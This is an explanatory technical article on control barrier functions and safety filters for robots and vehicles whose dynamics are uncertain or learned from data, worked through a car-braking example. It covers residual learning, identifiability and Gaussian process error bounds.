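# Data-driven barrier functions under uncertain or partly learned dynamics

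## What a barrier function is and where the dynamics enter it

A control barrier function helps keep a machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, out of states it must never reach. It assigns each state a number that is zero or positive inside a region that a suitable controller can keep the machine in indefinitely, and negative outside it. A program called a safety filter uses this number to check actions proposed by a person, a conventional controller or a neural network before they reach the machine. Many times a second, the filter calculates how fast the number would change under the proposed action. If the number would fall too fast, the filter substitutes the nearest action that slows the fall enough.

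Engineers have put such filters on walking robots, racing drones and a semi-trailer truck. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot aboard. The jet stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and position in every scenario, even when the pilot tried to break them.

To compute how fast the barrier function's value changes, the filter needs a rule for how the machine moves, called the dynamics. Engineers rarely know the dynamics exactly. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) counts deriving and verifying an accurate model among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. Cheap sensors and computing power have made it attractive to fill the gaps in the model with measurements. The barrier function may also come from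 data, and then the filter depends on both an imperfect model and an imperfect barrier function.

### State, action and dynamics

The state x is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the machine will do next, given what its controller does. The action u is whatever the controller can set directly, such as a motor torque or a braking force, and it always has limits. The dynamics give the rate of change of the state from the state and the action:

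x' = f(x) + g(x)u

The prime marks a rate of change over time. The drift, f(x), is how the state changes when the action is zero, and g(x) is how strongly each action affects each part of the state. Control theorists call dynamics of this form control-affine. The state may enter in any way, including through sines, squares or products, but the action enters only as a multiple of g(x). Many vehicles and robots fit this form when the action is a force or a torque, and with it the filter's calculation takes little compute.

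A car heading straight for a wall illustrates all the parts. Its state is the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the approach speed v, in metres per second. The car does not reverse, so v is never negative. The action u is the car's acceleration, which is negative during braking, and the brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s². The dynamics are d' = −v and v' = u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1) in the notation above.

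### Why "not yet in collision" is not enough

The failure set contains the states that must never occur. For the car, these are the states with d < 0, where the front bumper is inside the wall. Some states outside the failure set are also unsafe, because the car can no longer avoid a crash. For example, a car 9 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s needs v²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop under full braking, so even then it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s.

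Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same point with a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to turn away. Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the concept, which covers states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The depth of the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, as the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* illustrates. For the car, it is 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives the extreme case of a vehicle exactly at the wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. Its position is still permitted, although it cannot avoid the collision.

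*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe set as one that lies entirely outside the failure set and in which, from every state, some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set. Once a designer has fixed a controller, the property to check is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. The purpose of a barrier function is to establish this property.

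If the action sets a machine's velocity directly, as in simplified models of slow robot arms, the controller can always stop it instantly by commanding zero velocity. Every state outside a fixed obstacle is then safe, so there is no difference between states where a collision has not yet happened and states where it is still avoidable. Kim complains that some papers state their theorems for general control-affine systems and then run their experiments on models of this kind, where the dynamics never make a collision unavoidable. The complaint is fair and useful to remember when reading experimental results.

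### The barrier condition

The barrier function h has to be zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. One way to build it is to pick an emergency manoeuvre and ask how close to failure the machine would come if it started that manoeuvre now. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give this construction in general form. For the car the manoeuvre is full braking, and the closest approach to the wall is the current distance minus the stopping distance:

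h(d, v) = d − v²/10

So h is the gap in metres that would remain if the driver braked as hard as possible now. At v = 10 m/s, h is 5 when d = 15 m and −1 when d = 9 m.

The next step is to find how fast h changes. By the chain rule, h' is the gradient of h multiplied by the dynamics:

h' = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

The gradient ∇h lists how much h changes per unit change in each part of the state. For the car it is (1, −v/5), which gives h' = −v − (v/5)u. At 10 m/s under full braking, u = −5 and h' = 0. The gap that would remain stays the same because the car is already carrying out the emergency stop. At the same speed, h' = −10 if the car coasts and −14 if it accelerates at 2 m/s².

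A theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 gives the condition under which a given controller keeps the car in the safe set. If the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, where h = 0, the set is forward invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every point of that boundary. A filter could therefore do nothing until h reaches zero and then switch to the emergency manoeuvre. Wabersich and colleagues simulated such a filter on an inverted pendulum and found that the motor command chattered rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

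Early barrier methods instead required h' ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which would be too strict for the car. The inequality −v − (v/5)u ≥ 0 holds for a moving car only if u ≤ −5, so the driver would have to brake at full force even with the wall a kilometre away.

The modern barrier condition lies between these extremes:

h' + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the condition becomes h' ≥ −h, which implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t). A gap of 5 metres can then shrink to 2.5 metres in about 0.7 seconds and to 1.25 metres in another 0.7, but never reaches zero.

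Ames and colleagues state the main theorem of the field. Suppose every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the set's boundary. Then any controller that always picks such an action, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, makes the set forward invariant. Conversely, if any controller can make a closed and bounded set forward invariant, then the set's h satisfies the barrier condition for some α. In principle, requiring the condition therefore excludes no such set, provided the designer picks α well.

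The theorem applies only if at least one permitted action keeps h' at or above −α(h). Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier, which is any smooth function whose positive region avoids the failure set, from a valid one, for which somebody has checked that such an action exists everywhere it is required. The result of the check depends on the dynamics and action limits, which the machine fixes, and on h, α and the range of states for which to claim safety, which the designer chooses. Without the check, the guarantee is only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists. The car example passes the check because full braking is always available and gives h' = 0, which is at least −α(h) whenever h ≥ 0.

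### The safety filter

The filter takes the proposed action u_des and solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the permitted actions u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The constraint is linear in u because the dynamics are control-affine, and the usual limits on forces and torques are also linear. Computers solve such problems fast. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) mentions quadratic-program controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

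For the car no solver is necessary. Rearranging the barrier condition with α(h) = h gives u ≤ 5h/v − 5. At a speed of 10 m/s the limits are these:

| Distance d (m) | h (m) | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 | 10 | constant speed, no acceleration |
| 15 | 5 | braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 | 2 | braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 10 | 0 | full braking, 5 m/s² |
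| 9 | −1 | nothing: the condition needs 5.5 m/s² |

If the driver at 15 metres proposes to brake at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of 4 m/s² unchanged.

A steep α delays braking, while a shallow one starts it early, sometimes long before it is needed. At 15 metres, the filter would require no braking yet with α(h) = 2h, but 3.75 m/s² with α(h) = h/2. Every choice is safe for the car in theory, because full braking always satisfies the condition. With an unchecked candidate barrier, however, a steep α can let the machine reach the boundary too fast for its actuators to keep it from crossing.

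Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the barrier condition drives it back, because α(h) is negative there and h' has to be positive. This holds only if the actuators can supply the required force. In the last row of the table, h = −1 and the condition requires h' ≥ 1, but the car's brakes can achieve at most h' = 0. The car cannot recover because the boundary of its safe set is also the limit of what its brakes can do.

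The distance alone, h = d, does not work as the barrier because its rate of change, h' = −v, does not contain u, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The relative degree of a function is the number of times one has to differentiate it along the dynamics before the action appears. The distance d has relative degree two, because u first appears in d'' = −u, while d − v²/10 has relative degree one at any speed above zero.

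Constraints on position usually have relative degree two for machines with inertia. Ames and colleagues describe the exponential barrier function, which constrains a weighted sum of h, h' and the higher derivatives so that the action appears in the inequality. For the car, one such condition is d'' + 2d' + d ≥ 0, or u ≤ d − 2v. This works when the brakes are unlimited, but it takes no account of limits on the action. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, it requires braking of 8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, although they could stop the car in 10 metres.

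### A valid barrier already contains the dynamics

The dynamics enter the barrier condition in two places. First, f and g appear in the formula for h'. Second, h itself depends on the dynamics. The 10 in v²/10 is twice the braking limit, so a designer who does not know that limit cannot write down h.

Adaptive cruise control shows what happens when h ignores the limit on braking force. Ames and colleagues began their 2016 study with a common rule of thumb for following distance, "half the speedometer", or a gap of 1.8 seconds. Their barrier was the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the follower's speed. It has relative degree one and is valid if wheel force is unlimited. In simulation, the filter kept the gap only by exceeding the usual comfort limits on acceleration. They then derived new barriers from the permitted braking force.

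The same rule fails for the wall. At 30 m/s, any distance above 54 metres counts as safe under the rule, but a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop. The filter can also fail at lower speeds, because a car at the minimum allowed gap must brake at v/1.8 to stay within the rule, and this exceeds 5 m/s² when v is above 9 m/s.

The inverted pendulum of Wabersich and colleagues has the same problem in another form. The specification allows the pendulum to lean up to 0.3 radians, but the motor delivers at most 3 newton-metres, enough to hold a pendulum of the chosen mass and length still only up to about 0.15 radians. Beyond that angle, the pendulum falls unless it is already swinging back. Their barrier therefore certifies a region that extends to only about 0.16 radians.

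Nobody has a formula like d − v²/10 for a machine as complicated as a fighter jet. Singletary and colleagues instead have the filter simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the jet's current state. The value of h is the smallest margin along the simulated path, and the path must also end in a small region where the jet can remain indefinitely. Every evaluation of h uses the model of the dynamics, so errors in the model can make the barrier wrong.

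Some model errors are harmless. *Supplemental material for “Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs”* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) omits aerodynamic drag from the dynamics used to derive its cruise-control barriers, because drag only adds to the braking. Overestimating the strength of the brakes is harmful because it places the boundary of the safe set too close to the wall.

When the dynamics are known and there are few state variables, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can find the largest possible safe set directly. It computes, for every state, the best worst-case margin that any sequence of actions can achieve. Wabersich and colleagues did this for the pendulum on a grid of 101 by 201 points, in about a minute on a laptop. But at 100 points per variable, a grid for two state variables needs ten thousand points and a grid for six needs a trillion, which is one reason people write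 barriers by hand or learn them.

### What may come from data

Engineers can learn the dynamics, the barrier, or both from data. To learn the dynamics, they usually start from an approximate model, record how the machine moves, and fit the difference between the model's predictions and the recorded motion.

Data for the barrier comes from several sources. The simplest is a hand-written constraint, such as a minimum distance or a speed limit, which can label recorded states as permitted or forbidden. This describes the failure set but doesn't identify the states from which the system can still avoid failure. Demonstrations, recorded while a skilled operator controls the machine, show states and actions that the operator considers acceptable. A third source is a person who supervises a learning agent and takes over when the situation looks dangerous. Each takeover marks a state, and often an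 action, that the person was unwilling to let continue.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue for learning the barrier because designing one by hand takes deep knowledge of the system and does not scale to machines with many state variables. They train a neural network as the barrier from recorded demonstrations, without a model of the dynamics, but their filter still needs f and g when it runs to compute h'.

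*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) states that most data-driven filters depend on a learned or approximate model in this way. It identifies this dependence as their main weakness because errors from fitting the dynamics and errors from learning the barrier compound, making the filtered controller less safe.

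## Learning the part of the dynamics that the model leaves out

The approximate model that designers start from is called the nominal model. It has the same form as the true dynamics, and a hat marks its parts: f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u. The residual r is the difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model:

x' = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + r(x, u)

The residual consists of an error in the drift, f − f̂, and an error in the action gain, (g − ĝ)u. Learning the residual takes less data than learning the dynamics from scratch, because the nominal model already accounts for most of the motion.

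For the car approaching the wall, the nominal model is v' = u. Suppose the road slopes downhill, which adds 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration, and worn brakes deliver only 80% of the braking the controller commands. During braking, the true rule is v' = 0.5 + 0.8u, so the residual in the speed is 0.5 − 0.2u. The distance has no residual, since d' = −v holds for any car.

At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the filter permits braking of 2.5 m/s². Under the nominal model, this braking gives h' = −5, the fastest decrease the barrier condition allows in that state. But the car actually slows at only 1.5 m/s², so h' is −7.

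### From a recorded run to a corrected filter

The filter does not need the whole residual. It needs h', and the residual changes h' only through its product with the gradient of h:

h' = ∇h(x) · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + a(x) + b(x)·u

The term a(x) + b(x)·u is the projected residual, a single number for each state and action. The drift error contributes a(x) and the gain error contributes b(x)·u. For the car, with ∇h = (1, −v/5), the projected residual is −0.1v + 0.04vu, which equals −2 when v = 10 m/s and u = −2.5.

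Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, proposed learning this number from experiments. The engineer runs the machine with the nominal filter and records the state and action at short intervals. Each recorded state gives a value of h, and successive values give an estimate of h'. Subtracting the nominal model's prediction of h' leaves one sample of the projected residual. For the car, h falls from 5 to 4.305 in the first tenth of a second, a rate of −6.95. The nominal prediction was −5, so the sample is −1.95, close to the exact value of −2.

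A regression, often with a neural network, then fits functions â(x) and b̂(x) to the samples, and the filter adds them to the barrier condition:

∇h(x) · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + â(x) + b̂(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The condition is still linear in u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program. With a perfect fit, the car's filter requires a braking command of 3.75 m/s² at 15 metres instead of 2.5. On this slope and with these brakes, that command slows the car at 2.5 m/s², as the designer intended.

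One round is seldom enough because the corrected filter chooses different actions and takes the machine to states the first run never visited, where the fit may be poor. Taylor and colleagues therefore repeat the cycle in episodes. As in DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm, they pool the data from all episodes and refit after each one. They also blend the corrected controller with the original, giving the corrected one more weight in later episodes so the machine's behaviour changes gradually.

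They tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance, with a barrier that limited how far and how fast it could tip. In simulation, they changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without updating the filter's model. With the nominal filter, h fell below zero twice, but after ten episodes the corrected filter kept it positive. They then ran three episodes on a physical Segway with a barrier on the tipping rate alone, and h again became negative with the nominal filter and stayed positive with the learned one. They plot individual runs and give no failure rate. A follow-up on the same kind of machine, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), measured the projected error that remained after learning.

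### Learning the whole residual

The alternative is to learn the error in every part of the state. In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) go further and learn all of f and g from recorded states, actions and derivatives, using a Gaussian process, a regression method that also returns a variance. They build the control-affine form into the regression instead of using a simpler fit that treats x' as an arbitrary function of x and u. This makes learning more efficient and keeps the barrier condition linear in u.

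The drawback of learning the full dynamics is that there are more functions to learn. With n state variables and m actions, the full dynamics contain n(1 + m) unknown functions, while the projected residual contains 1 + m for each barrier. The Segway has four state variables and one action, so the full dynamics contain eight unknown functions and the projected residual contains two. For a walking robot with ten state variables and four motors, the numbers are fifty and five.

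The projected residual is easier to learn than a full residual, but it contains the gradient of h, so it works with only one barrier, while a full residual works with any. If the designer changes h, they have to run the regression again, but they can reuse the recorded states and actions.

A more serious limitation is that the projected residual corrects h' but not h. The barrier d − v²/10 assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². With worn brakes on the slope, the car can slow at only 3.5 m/s², so it needs 14.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed and 12 metres from the wall, h is still 2, but the corrected condition requires a braking command of 5.6 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 5. The car will hit the wall however accurately the network predicts h'. An engineer who had learned the full residual could calculate the 3.5 m/s² limit and rebuild the barrier as d − v²/7.

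Taylor and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that any barrier valid for the nominal model is also valid for the true system. They argue that this follows if the real machine has the same actuation capability as the model. Their definition of a barrier also places no limits on the action, so weak brakes cannot make a barrier invalid.

### Reinforcement learning on a walking robot

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) learned projected residuals for several constraints at once. They simulated RABBIT, a five-link, two-legged robot that had to place each foot on a stepping stone. The simulated robot had twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model. Two barriers constrained the position of the swinging foot, two more constraints kept the standing foot from slipping or lifting off, and a fifth kept the gait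 stable.

A neural network took in the robot's state and returned 25 numbers, which corrected the drift and action terms of all five constraints. The researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the corrected rates of change were closer to those computed by numerical differentiation, and lower when the robot fell.

After 133 training episodes, the robot crossed 20 randomly spaced stones without missing one. With the nominal filter, it broke the step-length limits after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. The learned correction also worked on a robot of normal mass (32 kg) carrying 43 to 72 kg on its torso, a kind of model error that training had not included.

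The method needs a nominal controller that keeps the robot upright long enough to collect data. When the robot had 0.7 times the model's mass and inertia, the nominal controller failed after one step, but training still succeeded. At 0.5 times, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds, and training failed too. Choi and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning is better for learning what the model leaves out than the ordinary regression Taylor and colleagues used.

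### When the action appears only in the second derivative

If the barrier is a position constraint such as h = d, the action appears only in h'', and the residual can enter at more than one point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control*, derived where. For relative degree two, the result is:

h' = (nominal h') + Δ₁(x)

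h'' = (nominal h'') + Δ₂(x) + Σ(x)u

The remainders Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the parts of the first and second derivatives that the nominal model misses. Δ₁ does not depend on the action u, because otherwise u would already appear in h'. Δ₂ includes the part of Δ₁'s rate of change that comes from the drift, so an error in the first derivative carries over into the second. The same pattern holds for higher relative degrees, where the action enters only the remainder of the last derivative. Wang and colleagues train neural networks to predict this last remainder, again using samples from numerical differentiation.

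In simulation, a robot with two driven wheels had to get past a round obstacle. Its wheel radius, wheel spacing or speed differed from the model by 30%. The remainder was learned from 40 trajectories, and the method was then tested in 50 runs from starting points likely to bring the robot close to the obstacle. With the nominal model, 28% of the runs were safe, and with the learned remainder all of them were. For a moving obstacle, the share of safe runs rose from 36% to 100%.

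The choice of state variables determines how much of this extra work is necessary. Choi and colleagues point out that if the state consists of positions and their velocities, the model error affects only the last derivative. For the car, h = d gives h' = −v exactly, and the slope and the brakes appear only in h'' = −0.5 − 0.8u. The wheeled robot's state contains its position and heading but no velocity. A wrong wheel radius therefore also causes an error in h', which appears in the barrier condition for relative degree two.

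### Learning from noisy measurements

These methods all need derivatives, which few sensors measure. Suppose a sensor measures the car's distance 100 times a second with errors of up to 1 millimetre. Estimating speed from successive readings gives an error of up to 0.2 m/s. Estimating acceleration from successive speeds gives an error of up to 40 m/s², eight times the brakes' maximum deceleration. Wang and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method. Choi and colleagues differentiate only once, because their robot's state already includes the joint velocities, but they also expect noisy estimates on real hardware.

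Smoothing the data first helps, within limits. Wabersich and colleagues compare several ways of estimating derivatives from Segway data. Raw differences, and a smooth curve that followed the measurements very closely, accumulated nearly twice the derivative error of looser curves, but the looser curves missed fine details of the motion. A regression can be only as accurate as the derivatives it learns from, so some error always remains after learning, and Wabersich and colleagues conclude that the filter has to tolerate it.

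*Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) improves on the methods of Taylor and Choi by not needing derivative estimates. It combines the nominal model with a neural network for the residual. An ordinary-differential-equation solver steps the combined model from a recorded state to the time of the next measurement, and training adjusts the network until the predicted states match the recorded ones. The measurements need not be evenly spaced. The method handles relative degree two. It can also retrain the network during operation on the last ten seconds of data, while the filter runs 100 times a second with the latest version.

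They tested it on a 38-gram quadrotor that had to stay at least 1 metre from a central point. Its reference path was a circle of radius 0.8 metres around that point, so the filter had to hold the quadrotor back all the way round. A fan blew across part of the path at 18 km/h. The table gives averages over ten runs for the stretches where the wind had a marked effect:

| Filter | Time with h < 0 | Lowest h | Distance from the boundary after the first minute |
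|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, no wind | 0% | 0.03 | 6.4 cm |
| Nominal model | 31.1% | −0.34 | 8.3 cm |
| Network trained only during flight | 35.3% | −0.55 | 4.3 cm |
| Network trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight | 15.9% | −0.24 | 4.2 cm |

Training the network beforehand halved the time the quadrotor spent in the forbidden zone. With a network that started untrained, the quadrotor eventually stayed closer to the boundary, but over the whole run it was unsafe slightly more often than with the nominal filter and went further into the forbidden zone. Pan and colleagues explain that this network needs more data to learn the residual. The last column measures distance on either side of the boundary, so a small value does not mean that the quadrotor was safe.

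In their simulations, the pre-trained network's safety depended heavily on whether the residual stayed the same. When a constant law pulled the robot towards the forbidden zone, the nominal filter was unsafe 95.8% of the time and the pre-trained network was never unsafe. When the force alternated between pulling and pushing, the pre-trained network was unsafe 68.5% of the time and the nominal filter 44.7%, although the network strayed less far into the forbidden zone. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adds a bound on the prediction error to protect the system while the network is still learning.

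### Telling the drift from the action gain

An error in the action gain causes an error in h' that grows with the action. At 10 m/s, the worn brakes change the car's h' by 1 under braking of 2.5 m/s² and by 2 under full braking. The error in h' is therefore largest when the filter intervenes most strongly. To correct it, the regression has to separate the gain error from the drift error, which may be impossible with the recorded data.

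Suppose the driver in the recorded runs always braked in proportion to speed, with u = −v/4. Three different models then fit every record exactly:

| Model | Residual in v' | Predicted v' at 10 m/s, u = −2.5 | Predicted v' at 10 m/s, u = −5 | Braking required at 15 m and 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at full strength, plus a push that grows with speed | 0.5 + 0.05v | −1.5 | −4.0 | 3.5 m/s² |
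| Brakes at 80% (the truth) | 0.5 − 0.2u | −1.5 | −3.5 | 3.75 m/s² |
| Brakes at 60%, plus air drag | 0.5 − 0.05v − 0.4u | −1.5 | −3.0 | 4.17 m/s² |

All three models have zero training error. If the regression returns the one with full-strength brakes, the filter brakes too little. Its command of 3.5 m/s² gives h' = −5.4, below the limit of −5. With the 60% model, the filter brakes more than necessary. More runs by the same driver would not distinguish the models, but one record of the car coasting at 10 m/s would, because the three models predict residuals of 1, 0.5 and 0 there.

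*Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) gives a general test for linear systems. The engineer stacks the recorded actions and states into a matrix with one column per time step. With n state variables and m actions, the matrix must have rank n + m, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. If every action is a fixed linear function of the state, the action rows are linear combinations of the state rows and the test fails. This is common because most controllers compute their actions from the state.

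Pan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the residual depends only on the state, which means trusting the nominal model's action gain. For the car, this assumption would select the model with full-strength brakes. Frequent retraining may partly compensate, since the fit then reflects the actions currently in use. Choi and colleagues added random noise to the actions during training to encourage exploration, and this noise also helps separate the two errors.

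A walking robot needs well-defined sequences of motor commands to stay upright, so collecting such varied data could damage it, as Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) note in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*. They warn that uniform data often produce models that have a low training error but control the robot badly. They therefore learn the two errors together, as the projected residual under the current controller k, a(x) + b(x)·k(x), which is a function of the state alone. Each new fit changes the controller and therefore the quantity to learn, so they repeat the process.

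In the car example, the nominal filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² at 15 metres, and the projected residual under that action is −2. Adding −2 to the barrier condition raises the required braking to 3.5. Under the new action the projected residual is −2.4, which raises the braking to 3.7, and the next round gives 3.74. The correct value is 3.75. The error shrinks fivefold in each round because the gain is off by a fifth. The error would grow if the real brakes were more than twice as strong as the model's. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave a general analysis of convergence to future work.

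They applied the method to AMBER-3M, a 22-kilogram robot that walks across stepping stones. In a simulation with limb inertia ten times the model's, the foot violated the barrier's limits by up to 2.0 cm, and the robot missed a stone and fell. Three episodes of learning reduced the largest violation to 0.3 cm. On the physical robot, where the model error came from joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia, two episodes reduced the largest violation from 9.2 to 1.9 cm. To allow for the remaining error, they used stones 10 cm wide but had the controller target a width of 8 cm.

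Safe control does not always require identifying f and g. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) considers data sufficient for stabilising a linear system if a single controller stabilises every model that fits the data. The same idea applies to the car. If the designer knows that the brakes have between 60% and 100% of their rated strength, a command of 4.17 m/s² satisfies the barrier condition for every such model that fits the driver's records. The car then brakes harder than it needs to, but the designer does not have to find out which model is correct.

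*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves a safety guarantee that does not require varied data, for systems whose unknown part can be described by a set of parameters. In one example, the system moved at nearly constant velocity, so the parameter estimates never converged, but it stayed safe. In another, a curved path around an obstacle varied the data enough for the estimates to converge. As they converge, the filter behaves more and more like one with an exact model. The guarantee also holds when the measured derivatives have bounded errors.

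## Gaussian process models and their error bounds

Gaussian process regression returns a standard deviation along with its best estimate. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them, and the filter can convert it into a safety margin. With only a best estimate, the filter could not distinguish a well-measured state from one the machine has never visited.

### The estimate and its standard deviation

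A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before looking at any data, the engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two points. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²))

The prior variance s² sets how large the function's values typically are. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two points can be before their values become nearly unrelated. The engineer then measures the function at N points and obtains a list of values y, each with noise of variance λ. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the measurements into a posterior distribution with this mean and variance:

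μ(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_N(x)

The matrix K contains the covariances between the measured points, k_N(x) contains the covariances between x and the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. The formulas assume a prior mean of zero, which suits a residual because, with no data, the best guess is that the nominal model is right.

Suppose the engineer commands braking of 2.5 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s and measures a residual of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration. Let the prior variance be 1, the noise variance 0.1 and the length-scale 5 m/s. With one measurement, K + λI is just the number 1.1, so the mean is k/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.1:

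| Speed (m/s) | Covariance k with the measured point | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The true residual under this command is 1 m/s² at every speed, so the estimate at 15 m/s is off by 0.45 m/s², about half a standard deviation. Far from the measurement, the mean returns to zero and the variance to 1.

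The variance formula depends on the measurement locations but not on the measured values y, so a surprising value does not widen the error band unless the engineer refits the kernel.

### A bound for every state at once

If the prior is right, the error at a single state chosen in advance lies within two standard deviations with 95% probability. This guarantee is too weak for a filter, because the machine passes through many states and one large error can cause a crash. If the errors at 100 states were independent, all would lie within two standard deviations only 1% of the time, and within three 76% of the time.

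A uniform bound covers all states together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unknown function r satisfies:

|r(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x

Proofs of such bounds make one of two assumptions about r. The first is that r is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. In that case, r must belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different points, and the limits of such sums. Each function in this space has a norm that measures its size and roughness together, and the engineer must supply an upper bound B on the norm of r. If the prior variance is 1, the absolute value of a function with norm B never exceeds B, but a function with small values can still have a very large norm if it changes sharply within a length-scale.

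*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) credits Srinivas and colleagues (2010) with the first bound of this kind and Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) with a much tighter one. In both bounds, β depends on the maximum information gain, the most that any N measurements could reveal about the function. This gain is hard to compute, and the resulting β is usually too large for control.

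Fiedler and colleagues observed that a controller needs the bound only once the data are in. They therefore replaced the maximum over all possible data sets with a quantity computed from the actual one. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, state a bound of this type that is equivalent to:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

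R bounds the size of the noise. For Gaussian noise, R is the standard deviation, so R/√λ is 1 if the engineer sets λ to the noise variance. The determinant grows with more measurements, but only its logarithm appears in the bound.

For the car's single measurement, with B = 2 and δ = 1%, β is 5.4 and the band at 10 m/s is ±1.63, hardly better than the ±2 that the norm alone guarantees. After 100 measurements at the same speed, β rises to 6.0, but the standard deviation falls to 0.03, which narrows the band to ±0.19.

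Raising the confidence level widens the error band only slightly. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements. With the squared-exponential kernel, β, the number of posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean, averaged 4.20 at 90% confidence and 4.88 at 99.99%. Even at 90%, the band contained the whole function every time, so the bound is somewhat loose.

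If the noise has a hard limit ρ, the bound can hold with certainty. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use this version in a barrier condition, with data that they update while the machine runs:

β = √(B² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + N)

With ρ² = 0.1 and B = 2, the car's single measurement gives β = 2.0 and a band of ±0.61. Taking 100 identical readings of 1 m/s² narrows the band only to ±0.32, because all the readings could be wrong by the full 0.316 in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove that error.

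The other assumption is that r is a random draw from the prior. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche made this assumption in 2019, using a grid over the states and a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability. At each grid point the posterior error is Gaussian, and it exceeds c standard deviations with probability at most e^(−c²/2). Adding these probabilities over M grid points shows that with c = √(2 ln(M/δ)), the bound holds at all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand points and δ = 1%, c is 4.8. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the function can change between grid points, and the band widens slightly to cover this.

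This approach needs no B, but its 99% probability is taken over functions drawn from the prior. A machine has only one set of dynamics, and if they are not typical of the prior, the 99% does not apply to them. Fiedler and colleagues prefer a bounded norm for this reason. The two assumptions are also incompatible for kernels such as the squared-exponential, because a function drawn from the prior has an infinite norm with probability one.

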